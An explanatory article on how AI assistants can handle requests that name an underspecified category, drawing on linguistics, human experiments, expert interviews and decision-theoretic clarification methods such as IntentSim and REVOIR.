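# How AI assistants should handle requests that name an underspecified category

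## What is an underspecified category?

People often name a category in a request to an AI assistant when the right answer depends on which member of it they mean. "Translate this into Portuguese" could refer to the Brazilian or the European written standard, which differ in vocabulary and grammar. In "Can I drink alcohol with my blood thinner?", "blood thinner" could mean any of several drugs, and they do not all carry the same cautions. The answer to "How much notice must my employer give me?" depends on which country, state or region's law applies, and the employee has not named one.

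A category named in a request is underspecified when its members call for different answers and neither the request nor its context settles which member the user means. If the user mentioned earlier that they are moving to Lisbon, or pasted in a list of medicines that includes warfarin, the assistant can answer for that city or medicine. Otherwise it has to handle the ambiguity, if only by guessing.

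### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

In everyday English and most of the computing literature, "ambiguous" covers all such requests. Linguists and philosophers call a word ambiguous only when it has more than one meaning. "Bank", for example, can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry reports wide agreement that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm counts as tall.

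A general word has a single meaning that covers several kinds of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) entry gives the example of "aunt", which applies to both a mother's sister and a father's sister. The word has one definition, a parent's sister, which doesn't specify the side of the family. Similarly, "statin" means a drug in a certain cholesterol-lowering class, such as simvastatin or pravastatin.

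Linguists have tests for telling ambiguity from generality. One test is whether a sentence that looks like a contradiction can be true. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward, but a person standing by a river could mean it. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot be true, and neither can "this is a statin but it isn't a statin". *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, Zwicky and Sadock's classic 1975 paper on such tests, warns that a difference in understanding is necessary for ambiguity but not sufficient. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" leaves open whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, whether she holds the post by birth or by merit, and which hand she writes with, but nobody would conclude that the sentence has dozens of meanings. Being able to narrow a word by adding another doesn't prove ambiguity either. A speaker can say "a white sweater", but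 "sweater" is not ambiguous between white ones and coloured ones. Likewise, the phrase "Brazilian Portuguese" does not give "Portuguese" two meanings.

Most category requests are therefore cases of generality, which a system can't detect from the wording alone. It can detect that "bank" is ambiguous because the dictionary has two entries for the word. But to notice that a question about statins is underspecified, it has to know the individual statins and know that they differ on the point in question.

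Some words are hard to classify as general or ambiguous. "Chinese" can cover a whole group of languages, including Cantonese, but many people use it to mean Mandarin. Zwicky and Sadock describe the same pattern in "dog", which means either any canine or a male one (hence "that dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch"), and they find that words with a broad sense and a narrower one inside it are the hardest to classify. Liebesman and Magidor (2022) say in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* that the tests for ambiguity are themselves disputed for words with related meanings. An assistant can mostly leave this argument to linguists, because a translation into "Chinese" has to be in a particular language whether the word is general or ambiguous.

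### A two-part test

General words usually do no harm, and they are so common that an assistant would never answer anything if it stopped to clarify each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Ambiguity* entry gives an example of when the missing detail matters. "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A customer will be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. The sentence means the same thing in both places, so the difference comes from the speaker's purpose.

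A usable test has two parts:

1. Would the correct answer differ between members?
2. Does this user need the answer for one of them?

A category in a request is underspecified when the answer differs among its members, the user means a particular member, and the context doesn't show which one. "What are statins for?" is not underspecified, because every statin lowers cholesterol and the same answer applies to all of them. "Can I take my statin with grapefruit?" is underspecified if the context doesn't identify the statin, because grapefruit interacts with some statins and hardly at all with others, and "my" refers to a single prescription.

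A request can meet one part of the test without meeting the other. Someone who asks "should I tell my surgeon that I take a blood thinner?" takes one particular drug, but the answer is yes whichever drug it is. Someone who asks "which statins interact with grapefruit?" wants to hear about all of them, so the answer should include how they differ. The test applies to the whole request, not to the word alone. For example, a request to translate just "good morning" into Portuguese doesn't require choosing a variety, because the phrase is "bom dia" in both Lisbon and São Paulo.

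Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize the first part in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, and state that their subject is underspecification, not ambiguity. They treat a question as a set of variables, constraints that link them, values already known, and a target variable Y, which is the answer. Let Ω be the set of complete situations that fit the constraints and the known values. The question has an answer if Y has the same value everywhere in Ω, and is underspecified if Y takes more than one value. For the grapefruit question, Ω contains one situation for each statin the user might be taking, and Y is "avoid it" in some and "no problem" in others.

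The same framework measures how much information is missing. Huang and colleagues define k as the smallest number of further facts that would determine Y, whatever those facts turned out to be. In one of their examples, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and telling all four apart takes three facts: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. For the grapefruit question, k is roughly 1 (the name of the drug). For the notice question, k is often higher because many laws tie the notice period to length of service, so an assistant that learns the country may still be unable to answer.

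In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as a different answer. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* that having varied answers is not enough to make a question ambiguous. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, which are all true together, while "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be answered with Tbilisi or Atlanta, which conflict. Under their working rule, two answers belong to the same reading if one response can include both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. They also do not count a question as ambiguous if all its readings lead to the same answer, because a system can then answer without asking for clarification.

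This rule works well for drugs and law, but its implications for matters of taste are less clear. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) classes "recommend me a good book" as underspecified, because the right book depends on the reader's age, interests and language. It contrasts this with "write a poem about AI", a well-specified request with endless valid answers. Lee and colleagues, however, count "how should I organize my desk?" as unambiguous because many different suggestions can all be valid, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to a list of ten books. The two views differ on whether an answer that is useless to the user but harmless counts as wrong. They agree when choosing the wrong member of the category could hurt someone, so the difference matters little for the most important requests.

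### Three users who type the same words

The second part of the test depends on the person, and the wording often reveals little about them. Suppose three people type "can you drink alcohol on blood thinners?" One takes warfarin but did not bother to name it. Another is looking after a father who has just come home from hospital with "blood thinners", and does not know there is more than one kind. The third is a nursing student who wants an overview before an exam. Research on question answering recognises at least the first two cases. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, note that users leave out details either for brevity or unintentionally, and Lee and colleagues add that users often underspecify because they lack knowledge of the subject.

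The warfarin patient is the easiest to help, because the assistant can ask which drug they mean and get a one-word reply. Starting the answer by naming the assumed drug is nearly as good, because the patient can quickly check it.

The carer is in a worse position because nothing in the reply will look wrong if the assistant silently answers for a different drug. Stating the assumption helps only if the carer realises that they need to check it, which is not obvious to someone who thinks all blood thinners are the same. Asking "Which anticoagulant is it?" may not get a useful reply either, but a question that explains that the drugs differ and that the name is on the box will probably get one. The carer therefore needs to learn that "blood thinner" covers different drugs before an answer about any one of them can be safe.

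Asking the student which drug they take only gets in the way, because they aren't taking one. The student needs to know what is true of the whole category, and then how its members differ. An answer about warfarin alone would be accurate but would leave out most of the subject, a failing that Kirsten and colleagues call epistemic narrowness.

Small cues help tell these people apart. The phrase "my blood thinner" makes it unlikely that the user is the student, but it doesn't help distinguish the patient from someone who has never looked at the box. The assistant is often unsure both which member of the category is relevant and what sort of user is asking.

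### The possible responses

An assistant has five basic options when a request names an underspecified category. The table shows each option applied to the request "Can I take my statin with grapefruit?"

| Response | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Silent choice | Replies "no, avoid it", which is right for simvastatin, and does not mention that other statins differ |
| Stated assumption | Replies "assuming that you take simvastatin, avoid it" |
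| Answer for all | Gives a separate labelled answer for each common statin |
| Answer at the level of the category | Replies that some statins interact with grapefruit and others do not, and suggests asking a pharmacist |
| Clarifying question | Asks which statin the user takes |

Published work usually lists fewer options. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) give their assistant three: guess one reading, answer for several, or ask. They argue that none of these is always best. Several answers at once are cumbersome on a small screen or through a speaker, and a driver cannot read them. Asking lengthens the conversation, which some users dislike. A best guess may be acceptable when little is at stake. Their list does not treat a guess that the assistant announces as a separate option, though the announcement could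 make a good deal of difference to the carer in the example above.

Saparina and Lapata favour answering every reading, in a numbered list that pairs each one with its answer. They compare this with a clarifying question, which takes another round of conversation, and with a single flowing answer that covers every reading but leaves the user to work out which part applies. Some tasks don't allow a flowing answer. Their example is a request to search a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the program has to run one query or the other. Translation has the same problem, since a text that is half Brazilian and half European Portuguese suits neither group of readers. Saparina and Lapata limit a response to five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may work better when there are more.

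An answer about the whole category suits some requests better than others. It completely and correctly answers "what are statins for?", and it is a good starting point for the student. For a patient about to drink grapefruit juice, it is true but doesn't tell them whether the juice is safe. Assistants can also combine responses, for instance by answering for the most likely member and ending with a question.

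### AmbigQA

Much of the research on these choices rests on one set of questions, AmbigQA, which Sewon Min and colleagues released in 2020. They started from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. For each question, annotators looked for every plausible answer, then rewrote the question once per answer so that each version had only that answer. The dataset, formally named AmbigNQ but called by either name in later papers, has 14,042 questions, over half of which have more than one answer. Su and Cardie (2026) drew 1,000 of them at random for *Knowing but Not Showing*. Annotators had labeled 575 of these ambiguous and split them into 2,460 narrower questions, or about 4.3 each.

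Su and Cardie sort the ambiguous questions into types, and only two come close to category requests. One type leaves out the version, as in "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in the films from 1982, 1999 and 2014. The other leaves out the place, as when someone asks when a television series starts and the answer differs between the United States and Britain. "Who is Ben Stone?" is closer to "bank" than to "statin", because several unrelated characters share that name. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), other researchers present CAmbigNQ, a dataset that pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question. A language model drafted the clarifying questions, and people corrected them where necessary.

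AmbigQA lists some readings that no one would plausibly intend. Berant and colleagues found such readings when they inspected the data by hand, and they kept only the questions on which Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the human annotators about whether the question was ambiguous. Lee and colleagues found a different problem, readings that are plausible but do not conflict. "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" was labelled ambiguous because annotators had answered with a peak, a state and a country, all of which describe the same place. Of the 1,679 questions they kept from their sample, they changed 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous, about a third of those originally labelled ambiguous, and only 15 the other way. The figure of "over half" is thus probably too high, and a test that uses the original labels will sometimes penalise a model for sensibly answering straight away.

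These experiments are also limited because they have no real users. The questions are mostly trivia, and researchers have to supply an intention because they can't ask the people who typed them what they meant. Berant and colleagues pick one of the listed readings at random, with equal probability, although real users surely favour some readings over others. Lee and colleagues exclude questions whose answer depends on who is asking, such as "what's my IP address?", because the correct answer would not stay fixed. They would presumably also exclude "Can I take my statin with grapefruit?"

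## How do people respond when a request leaves the category open?

Bartenders and librarians also get requests that name a category without saying which member the speaker wants. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how people choose between acting on such a request and asking for clarification.

### Short menus and long menus

In the first experiment, 125 native English speakers from Britain and the United States read scenes in which someone asks a question like "What drinks do you have?" In this example, the bar sells either two or four each of cocktails and soft drinks, so a full answer names four or eight drinks. The scene also describes the customers as either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one particular kind. Participants chose between listing every drink, listing only the cocktails, listing only the soft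 drinks, and asking what the customer wanted.

When the menu was short, participants who did not know the customer's preference were much more likely to list everything than those who did, but no more likely to ask. When the menu was long, they were much more likely to ask. Participants who knew the preference and had a long menu more often listed only the kind the customer probably wanted.

On the long menu, not knowing the preference multiplied the odds of asking by about five. A bartender who would otherwise ask one customer in five would then ask a little over half of them. On the short menu, it multiplied the odds of listing everything by about seven. The 95% credible intervals (the ranges that probably contain the true effect) run from about 2 to 12 for asking and from about 2 to 42 for listing, so the direction of each effect is much more certain than its size. Tsvilodub and colleagues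 also predicted that uncertainty would not change how often people listed everything on the long menu. They found no clear change, but the interval is wide enough to include a large increase.

Each partial list in the experiment stated its assumption as a condition, such as "if you'd like a soft drink, we have these", so participants could not choose a kind of drink without saying so. Those who gave a partial list without knowing the customer's preference tended to pick the kind the scene had mentioned last, which has nothing to do with what the customer wants.

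### Opening a cabinet and breaking down a door

The second experiment tested requests for action with 120 participants, two of whom were excluded for failing attention checks. In one scene, a friend in a small kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" A mistake would be minor in some scenes, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and serious in others, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take each possible action, to ask which one the speaker meant, or to respond in some less helpful way, such as saying "OK" and doing nothing.

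Adding a second option, such as a second cabinet in the kitchen scene, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but adding a third didn't change it. When mistakes had worse consequences, the rating for asking rose by only about 4.5 points, and the interval for that effect starts just above zero. Ratings for acting straight away fell by about 26 points with the second option and another 8 with the third. Part of this fall may occur only because someone who would open either of two cabinets at random has to divide their rating between them.

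Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the pattern as a two-step decision. People first judge whether they know enough to act, and any real doubt makes them consider asking. They compare the available actions only if they decide against asking. In the computational model the team fitted to the drinks data, the first step depends on expected regret, which is how much a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information.

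A sledgehammer made surprisingly little difference. One possible reason is that asking had no downside in these scenes. Nobody was in a hurry, the friend never got annoyed, and the experiment did not vary how inconvenient it was to ask. Under those conditions, it makes sense to ask about a cabinet almost as readily as about a door. The finding that a third option adds nothing may not hold for a category with ten or twenty members, since three cabinets are still very few.

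### What people do when a mistake is easy to fix

In some real conversations, people ask for clarification much less than these ratings suggest. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 typed dialogues from a building task in the video game Minecraft. In each, an "architect" tells a "builder" how to build a structure that only the architect can see. The researchers identified 40 phrases that could refer to two or more things, and only one was even close to the subject of a later clarifying question.

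Many of these phrases were harmless. If the architect says "that's perfect", it hardly matters whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. In other cases the ambiguity did cause mistakes, and the pair fixed them afterwards. One builder misunderstood "the previous one" and placed blocks in the wrong spot. The architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder corrected the work and asked "like that?" Builders did ask questions when they were unsure what the task required, for example "both sides or just this one?" (Language models given the same dialogues did roughly the opposite, asking more about ambiguous phrases and less about the task.)

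Guessing works in this game because the architect watches the result appear and can object within seconds. Participants in the kitchen scenes had to say in advance what they would do, so they couldn't try something and see how the friend reacted. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that people ask less when the other person can catch a wrong guess early.

### Saying enough, and knowing that it was understood

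The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity helps explain these choices. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposed that speakers give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. A bartender who knows that the customer wants a soft drink can work out how much to say, but one who doesn't know can't apply the maxim properly and has to either say too much or find out. Saying too much is a minor fault when there are four drinks to list, but a bigger one when there are eight.

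Grice was unsure about the second half of the maxim, since excess information might only waste time. But he also suggested that it can mislead, because listeners may assume the speaker had a reason for including it. An answer that covers every member of a category could mislead in this way. A patient on pravastatin who is given a list covering every statin may think the grapefruit warning for simvastatin applies to them, unless the labels are very clear.

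The other idea is grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. According to Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, people aim for a shared belief that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand, not perfectly, and they try to get there with the least combined effort. This fits the Minecraft builders, for whom a guess and a correction often take less work than a question and an answer. It also fits the finding that people ask somewhat more often when mistakes are serious, because "well enough" is a higher standard for a sledgehammer than for a cabinet door.

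Grounding depends on evidence of understanding, and an appropriate reply is a common form of it. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a Marx Brothers joke in which a woman asks Chico where she can get a hold of him, and he replies that he is very ticklish. His answer makes the misunderstanding obvious, so she rephrases the question. If an assistant silently picks one statin and replies "no, avoid grapefruit," the user gets no such clue, because the reply would sound appropriate for any statin.

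People can also check what someone means easily by suggesting an answer. In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded conversations, a speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park, and the listener asks whether that means Joe Wright, so a "yes" is enough to settle it. An assistant can do the same by asking "Do you mean simvastatin?", which is easier to answer than an open question if the guess is likely to be right.

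### How experts answer badly framed questions

The bartender's customer in the experiment knows what they want, but experts often deal with people who don't know enough to ask a good question. For *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis (2025) interviewed 26 people who regularly answer difficult questions from the public, including 11 healthcare professionals, four lawyers and four librarians. The researchers found three strategies.

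When a question is too broad, experts "zoom in" by asking for details. A hotel concierge in Las Vegas often hears "What's the best restaurant on the Las Vegas strip?" She first asks about the type of food, because that rules out more restaurants than the budget would. A travel agent has found that clients don't like to state their budget, so she mentions a cheaper destination, such as Mexico, and a luxury one, such as the Caribbean, and adjusts her suggestions to their reactions.

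Experts "zoom out" when a question is too narrow. After searching the internet, a patient with a high white blood cell count asked a doctor, "Could I have lymphoma?" The doctor explained the risk factors, none of which applied, and went through the more likely causes. Experts "reframe" when a question doesn't state the person's real concern. A patient asked a diabetes nurse, "Will I need insulin forever?" The nurse found out that the patient was mainly worried about whether insulin would affect their eligibility for weight-loss medication. An accurate answer about insulin might never have addressed that worry.

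With blood thinners, an answer about the specific drug suits the warfarin patient, but the carer first needs an answer about blood thinners in general. Experts sometimes go further and teach people how to decide for themselves. When a family asked a nurse practitioner whether to change a wound dressing every day, he told them to look at how much the wound was draining and whether changing the dressing hurt. His answer applies to wound dressings in general, but people can still act on it because it tells them what to check.

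For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor (1968) interviewed librarians and information specialists about how they work out what a visitor needs. He says this is difficult because visitors have to describe something they do not know. Visitors also adjust their questions to what they think the library can provide, and he calls the result a "compromised" need. One visitor asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but was working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. A request can therefore be too specific as well as too general, and the category a user names may not be the one they need.

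The librarians thought the most important thing to find out was why the person wanted the information. People who cannot define what they want can often explain what they need it for. The carer, for instance, can easily say that their father came home yesterday and would like wine with dinner. That tells the assistant that someone is about to act on the answer, even though it doesn't identify the drug.

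Taylor also considered how a library could help people who search without a librarian. He mainly recommended showing them the alternatives, along with what each one means and where it leads. For the grapefruit question, an assistant could write "Some statins, such as simvastatin, interact with grapefruit, and others, such as pravastatin, hardly do. Which name is on your box?"

Both studies are more useful as collections of techniques than as evidence that the techniques work. Neither measured whether people ended up with better answers. Freeman and colleagues recruited people who could already describe a strategy for handling complex questions, and relied on what those people said they did. Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, points out that Taylor does not explain how he chose his interviewees or analysed what they told him.

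### How far this applies to an assistant

An assistant that communicates by text has less to go on than most of these people. A nurse can look at the patient and the chart, and the travel agent can see a client wince at a price. Clark and Brennan list shared surroundings and being able to see each other among the features that make grounding easier, and note that people have to use other techniques when a medium lacks them. An assistant can look for clues earlier in the conversation or ask for a photo of the box, but it can't easily replace the puzzled look that shows a speaker that something has gone wrong. If a user reads an answer about the wrong drug and closes the window, the assistant can't distinguish that silence from a satisfied user's. These limits are a reason for an assistant to ask, or at least state its assumption, more often than a person would face to face.

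An assistant can also write eight labelled answers with almost no effort, while a bartender has to recite eight drinks. If people ask questions mainly to save themselves the trouble of a long reply, an assistant doesn't need to copy them. But long replies also take effort to hear or read, and Clark and Brennan count that effort as part of the total that people try to keep down. The drinks experiment can't show whose effort people are trying to save, because a longer list is more work for both the bartender and the customer. At least one of Freeman and colleagues' experts, a receptionist at a state park, was thinking of the listener. She said that she had "a spreadsheet of information" in her head and didn't want to unload it all on visitors.

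Written lists are easier to use than spoken ones because a reader can skip to the relevant line and return to it later. An assistant can therefore reasonably cover more members of the category than a bartender would, as long as users can tell which line applies to them. It can also combine a partial answer with a question, which participants in the drinks experiment could not do.

The Minecraft builders' habit of guessing first and fixing mistakes later is harder to apply to AI assistants, because it suits tasks in which the user can see that the guess was wrong. Someone from Lisbon who asks for a Portuguese translation and gets "ônibus", the Brazilian word for a bus, will notice and can ask for "autocarro" instead. A user who doesn't read Portuguese will send the translation off without knowing that anything is wrong.

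## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

Whether an assistant should guess, ask, or answer for every member of the category depends on how likely each reading is, how bad a wrong answer would be, and how much trouble a question or a longer reply would give the user. The assistant can use decision theory to weigh these factors together. It estimates the expected value of each response, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the response with the highest.

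### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user pastes in a page of text and writes "Translate this into Portuguese." The assistant estimates a 0.8 probability that they want Brazilian Portuguese and a 0.2 probability that they want European Portuguese. A translation into the right variety is worth 10 to the user, and one into the wrong variety is still worth 4, because readers in Lisbon can follow a Brazilian text. Answering a question subtracts 1.5 for the user's time and patience. Receiving two translations subtracts 2, because the user has to find the one they need.

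- Picking Brazilian: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8
- Asking: 10 − 1.5 = 8.5
- Giving both: 10 − 2 = 8

The assistant should therefore pick Brazilian. But if the text is going to print, the wrong variety might be worth −20, because the user might have to pay for a second print run. Picking is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, so asking is best. For a two-word greeting in a casual message (one that differs between the varieties, unlike "bom dia"), giving both might reduce the value by only 0.5, which makes it the best choice.

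| Request | Pick Brazilian | Ask | Give both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of ordinary text | **8.8** | 8.5 | 8 |
| The same page, going to print | 4 | **8.5** | 8 |
| A two-word casual greeting | 8.8 | 8.5 | **9.5** |

The probabilities affect only the first column. The user gets the right translation whether the assistant asks which variety they want or gives both, so the choice between these two depends on which takes less effort. A list gets longer with every member of the category, while a question stays about the same length. This fits the behavior of the people who played bartender, who listed the options when the menu was short but asked a question when it was long.

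The same numbers determine how sure the assistant must be before it guesses. Picking the likelier reading is better than asking when the chance of being wrong times the loss from being wrong is less than the cost of the question. The loss on the ordinary page is 6 (10 minus 4), so the assistant should ask if it is less than 75% sure. The loss on the print job is 30, so it should ask if it is less than 95% sure.

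Stating an assumption can raise the value of a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant translates the ordinary page into Brazilian Portuguese and says so. A user who wanted European Portuguese asks for it and gets a value of 8 instead of 10 because of the delay. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, which is better than any of the three options in the table. But if the user ignores or doesn't understand the note, the value falls back to 8.8. For the print job, if only half the users who needed European Portuguese acted on the note, the expected value would be 6.8, and asking would still be better.

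### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better the assistant expects to do after learning something than by acting now. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain how health researchers use it to decide whether a new study is worth funding. They call the value of removing all uncertainty the expected value of perfect information. In the translation example, an assistant would always score 10 if it knew the variety and averages 8.8 if it has to guess, so perfect information is worth 1.2 points. That is less than the 1.5 points lost by asking, whereas in the print job example perfect information is worth 6.

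Expected regret gives the same figure by another route. Regret is the difference between the best result available in a situation and the result of the action taken. If the assistant picks Brazilian, its regret is 0 with a user who wanted Brazilian and 6 with one who wanted European, which averages 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The two quantities are always equal when the assistant takes the action with the highest expected value. In symbols, if U(r, a) is the value of action a under reading r, both are

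Σ p(r) · max U(r, a) − max Σ p(r) · U(r, a)

where each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the reading before acting, and the second is the best average result for someone who doesn't. Boncompte Pons (2018) credits Szaniawski with the result, in a 1967 paper that calls the regret "opportunity cost". Tsvilodub and colleagues use the equivalence in their model of human choices, where the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret.

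Users' replies rarely give perfect information. Some people will answer "just normal Portuguese", which doesn't identify the variety they want. If one user in five answers this way, regardless of the variety they want, the question is worth 0.96 instead of 1.2. Expected regret is therefore an upper limit on what a question can be worth, and an assistant can rule out asking whenever the cost exceeds that limit.

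A clarifying question isn't useful if the answer can't change the response, however uncertain the assistant is. For instance, if a user only wants to know whether to tell their surgeon about a blood thinner, the assistant doesn't need to ask which one, because the answer is yes for all of them. Methods that measure only uncertainty can lead the assistant to ask anyway.

### IntentSim

An assistant has to estimate these quantities, because users don't supply them. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, concentrate on the probabilities. Their method, IntentSim, has four steps:

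1. A language model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. The same model plays the user and answers the question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The program treats each group's share of the replies as its probability and calculates the entropy, which is zero if all ten replies agree and highest if they are spread evenly.

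When prompted to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, the model generated a clarifying question about the type of trunk. Six of the ten simulated users meant the back of a car and four meant a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. For a question about how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston has, eight meant awards won and two meant nominations, which gives 0.72 bits.

A clarifying question is useful only if the uncertainty comes from the request and the model can answer well once the user resolves it. A model can also be uncertain for reasons no user can help with, such as not having learned the French for a word, which is why Zhang and Choi simulate users' replies. In their tests, GPT-3 preferred the right French translation of an ambiguous sentence 50% of the time without a clarifying exchange and 86% of the time with one. LLaMA-2 models, which had been trained on too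 little French, did slightly worse with the exchange than without it.

The test of IntentSim, a method for choosing which requests to clarify, limited the share of requests the assistant could ask about and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. Asking about a random 10% of requests gets 10% of the improvement. With IntentSim, GPT-3 got 17% by asking about 10% of AmbigQA questions and 49% by asking about 30%. A small LLaMA-2 model using IntentSim to ask about 10% of requests got 24% on a test of logical inference but only 6% on AmbigQA, which is worse than random. An older method that measures how much the model's own answers vary matched IntentSim exactly with GPT-3 on AmbigQA. The models are several generations old, and a separate model that had seen the list of possible interpretations wrote the clarifying questions, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current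 assistant would do on its own.

In these tests, clarification improved GPT-3's AmbigQA score by 18 points when every reading counted equally, but by only 10 when readings were weighted by how the original annotators had understood the question. Many requests have several possible readings but one that most people intend. Zhang and Choi's example is "She's from Boston", which hardly ever refers to Boston, Georgia.

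Entropy doesn't measure what is at stake. The ordinary page, the print job and the greeting all have the same 0.8 and 0.2 split, and so the same entropy of 0.72 bits, but each needs a different response. IntentSim can rank requests by how unclear they are, but someone still has to decide how many questions are worth asking.

### Adding the stakes

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate whether a clarifying question is worth asking. The decision depends on how ambiguous the request is, how serious a mistake would be, and how much effort a question demands. The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then considers several questions, predicts the possible answers to each, and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received each answer. The value of a question is the average value of the best action after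 the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the question's cost, and repeats the process until no question is worth its cost. Then it acts.

This approach was tested on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two guessing games, the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals or diagnose one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. The other two tasks were choosing a flight for someone with a record of past choices and shopping online from instructions with details removed. The alternatives to this approach included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

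Two games show how the stakes affect when an assistant should stop asking questions. Both had a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the medical game, the assistant was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and a threshold rule would have stopped there with the wrong answer. The assistant continued because another question was still worth about 0.70, and by the thirteenth question its answer had changed to constipation. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. The threshold rule continued to question 17 and reached the same answer.

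With Dong and colleagues' method, GPT-4.1 scored as well on the flight task after an average of 1.5 questions as it did when it always asked four. On the combined guessing games, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.1 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.5, but always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.4. With Gemini, the method beat the best tuned alternative at penalties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 per question, with the largest gain at 0.05 (5.0 against 3.7), but it lost at the two highest penalties. At 0.20 per question it scored −0.96, when not asking at all would have scored 0, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions.

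The method's main practical advantage is that it needs no tuning. A developer can find a good confidence threshold for one task, but the best threshold varies with the task and the burden of asking, and a general assistant gets many kinds of requests. However, Dong and colleagues tested the method with closed questions and fixed sets of possible answers, a setup that fits identifying one of 15 diseases better than answering a request for legal advice.

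### When the user can correct the answer

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that works with open-ended questions and answers and allows for corrections. A language model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts five possible questions, predicts the reply to each one under every guess, and estimates how good its final answer would be after that reply. It compares the value of asking the best question with the value of answering now. If the user can object to a wrong answer, the value of answering now includes what the assistant would learn from the objection. Messages carry no penalty up to a set number of words, then a penalty that rises with length.

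Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran their main test on 200 questions from CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 AmbigQA questions, each paired with the conditions under which different answers are right. One language model played the user and another scored answers from 0 to 1. In one version the first answer ended the conversation, and in the other the simulated user could reject it and explain. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. REVOIR and a variant that aims only to reduce uncertainty had the same word limit.

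| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, user can object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 4.4 | 0.55 | 2.2 + 1.3 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR, aiming only to reduce uncertainty | 6.9 | 0.52 | 6.8 + 1.3 | 0.57 |
| Ask until uncertainty is below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Reason in words before each step (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 | not applicable | not applicable |

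The scores differ only slightly, partly because there was little room for improvement. The same model scored only 0.62 when it was shown the correct answer and asked to reword it. The number of questions varied much more. REVOIR asked half as many when users could object as when they couldn't, while the other methods asked about the same number or more. Like the Minecraft builders, REVOIR guesses and then fixes its mistakes, but only when someone is there to notice them.

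REVOIR also did well on a household task in which an assistant cooks meals for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. However, it needs more computing, and on the question-answering test it used four to eight times as much text as ReAct.

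Once Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had more than minimal time to reason, its direct answers beat every method that asked clarifying questions, because they covered several readings at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. The marking scheme didn't penalize length, so the model lost no marks for covering every reading. REVOIR doesn't consider this option separately, and an assistant that compares only asking with answering for one reading may miss the best response to a short factual question.

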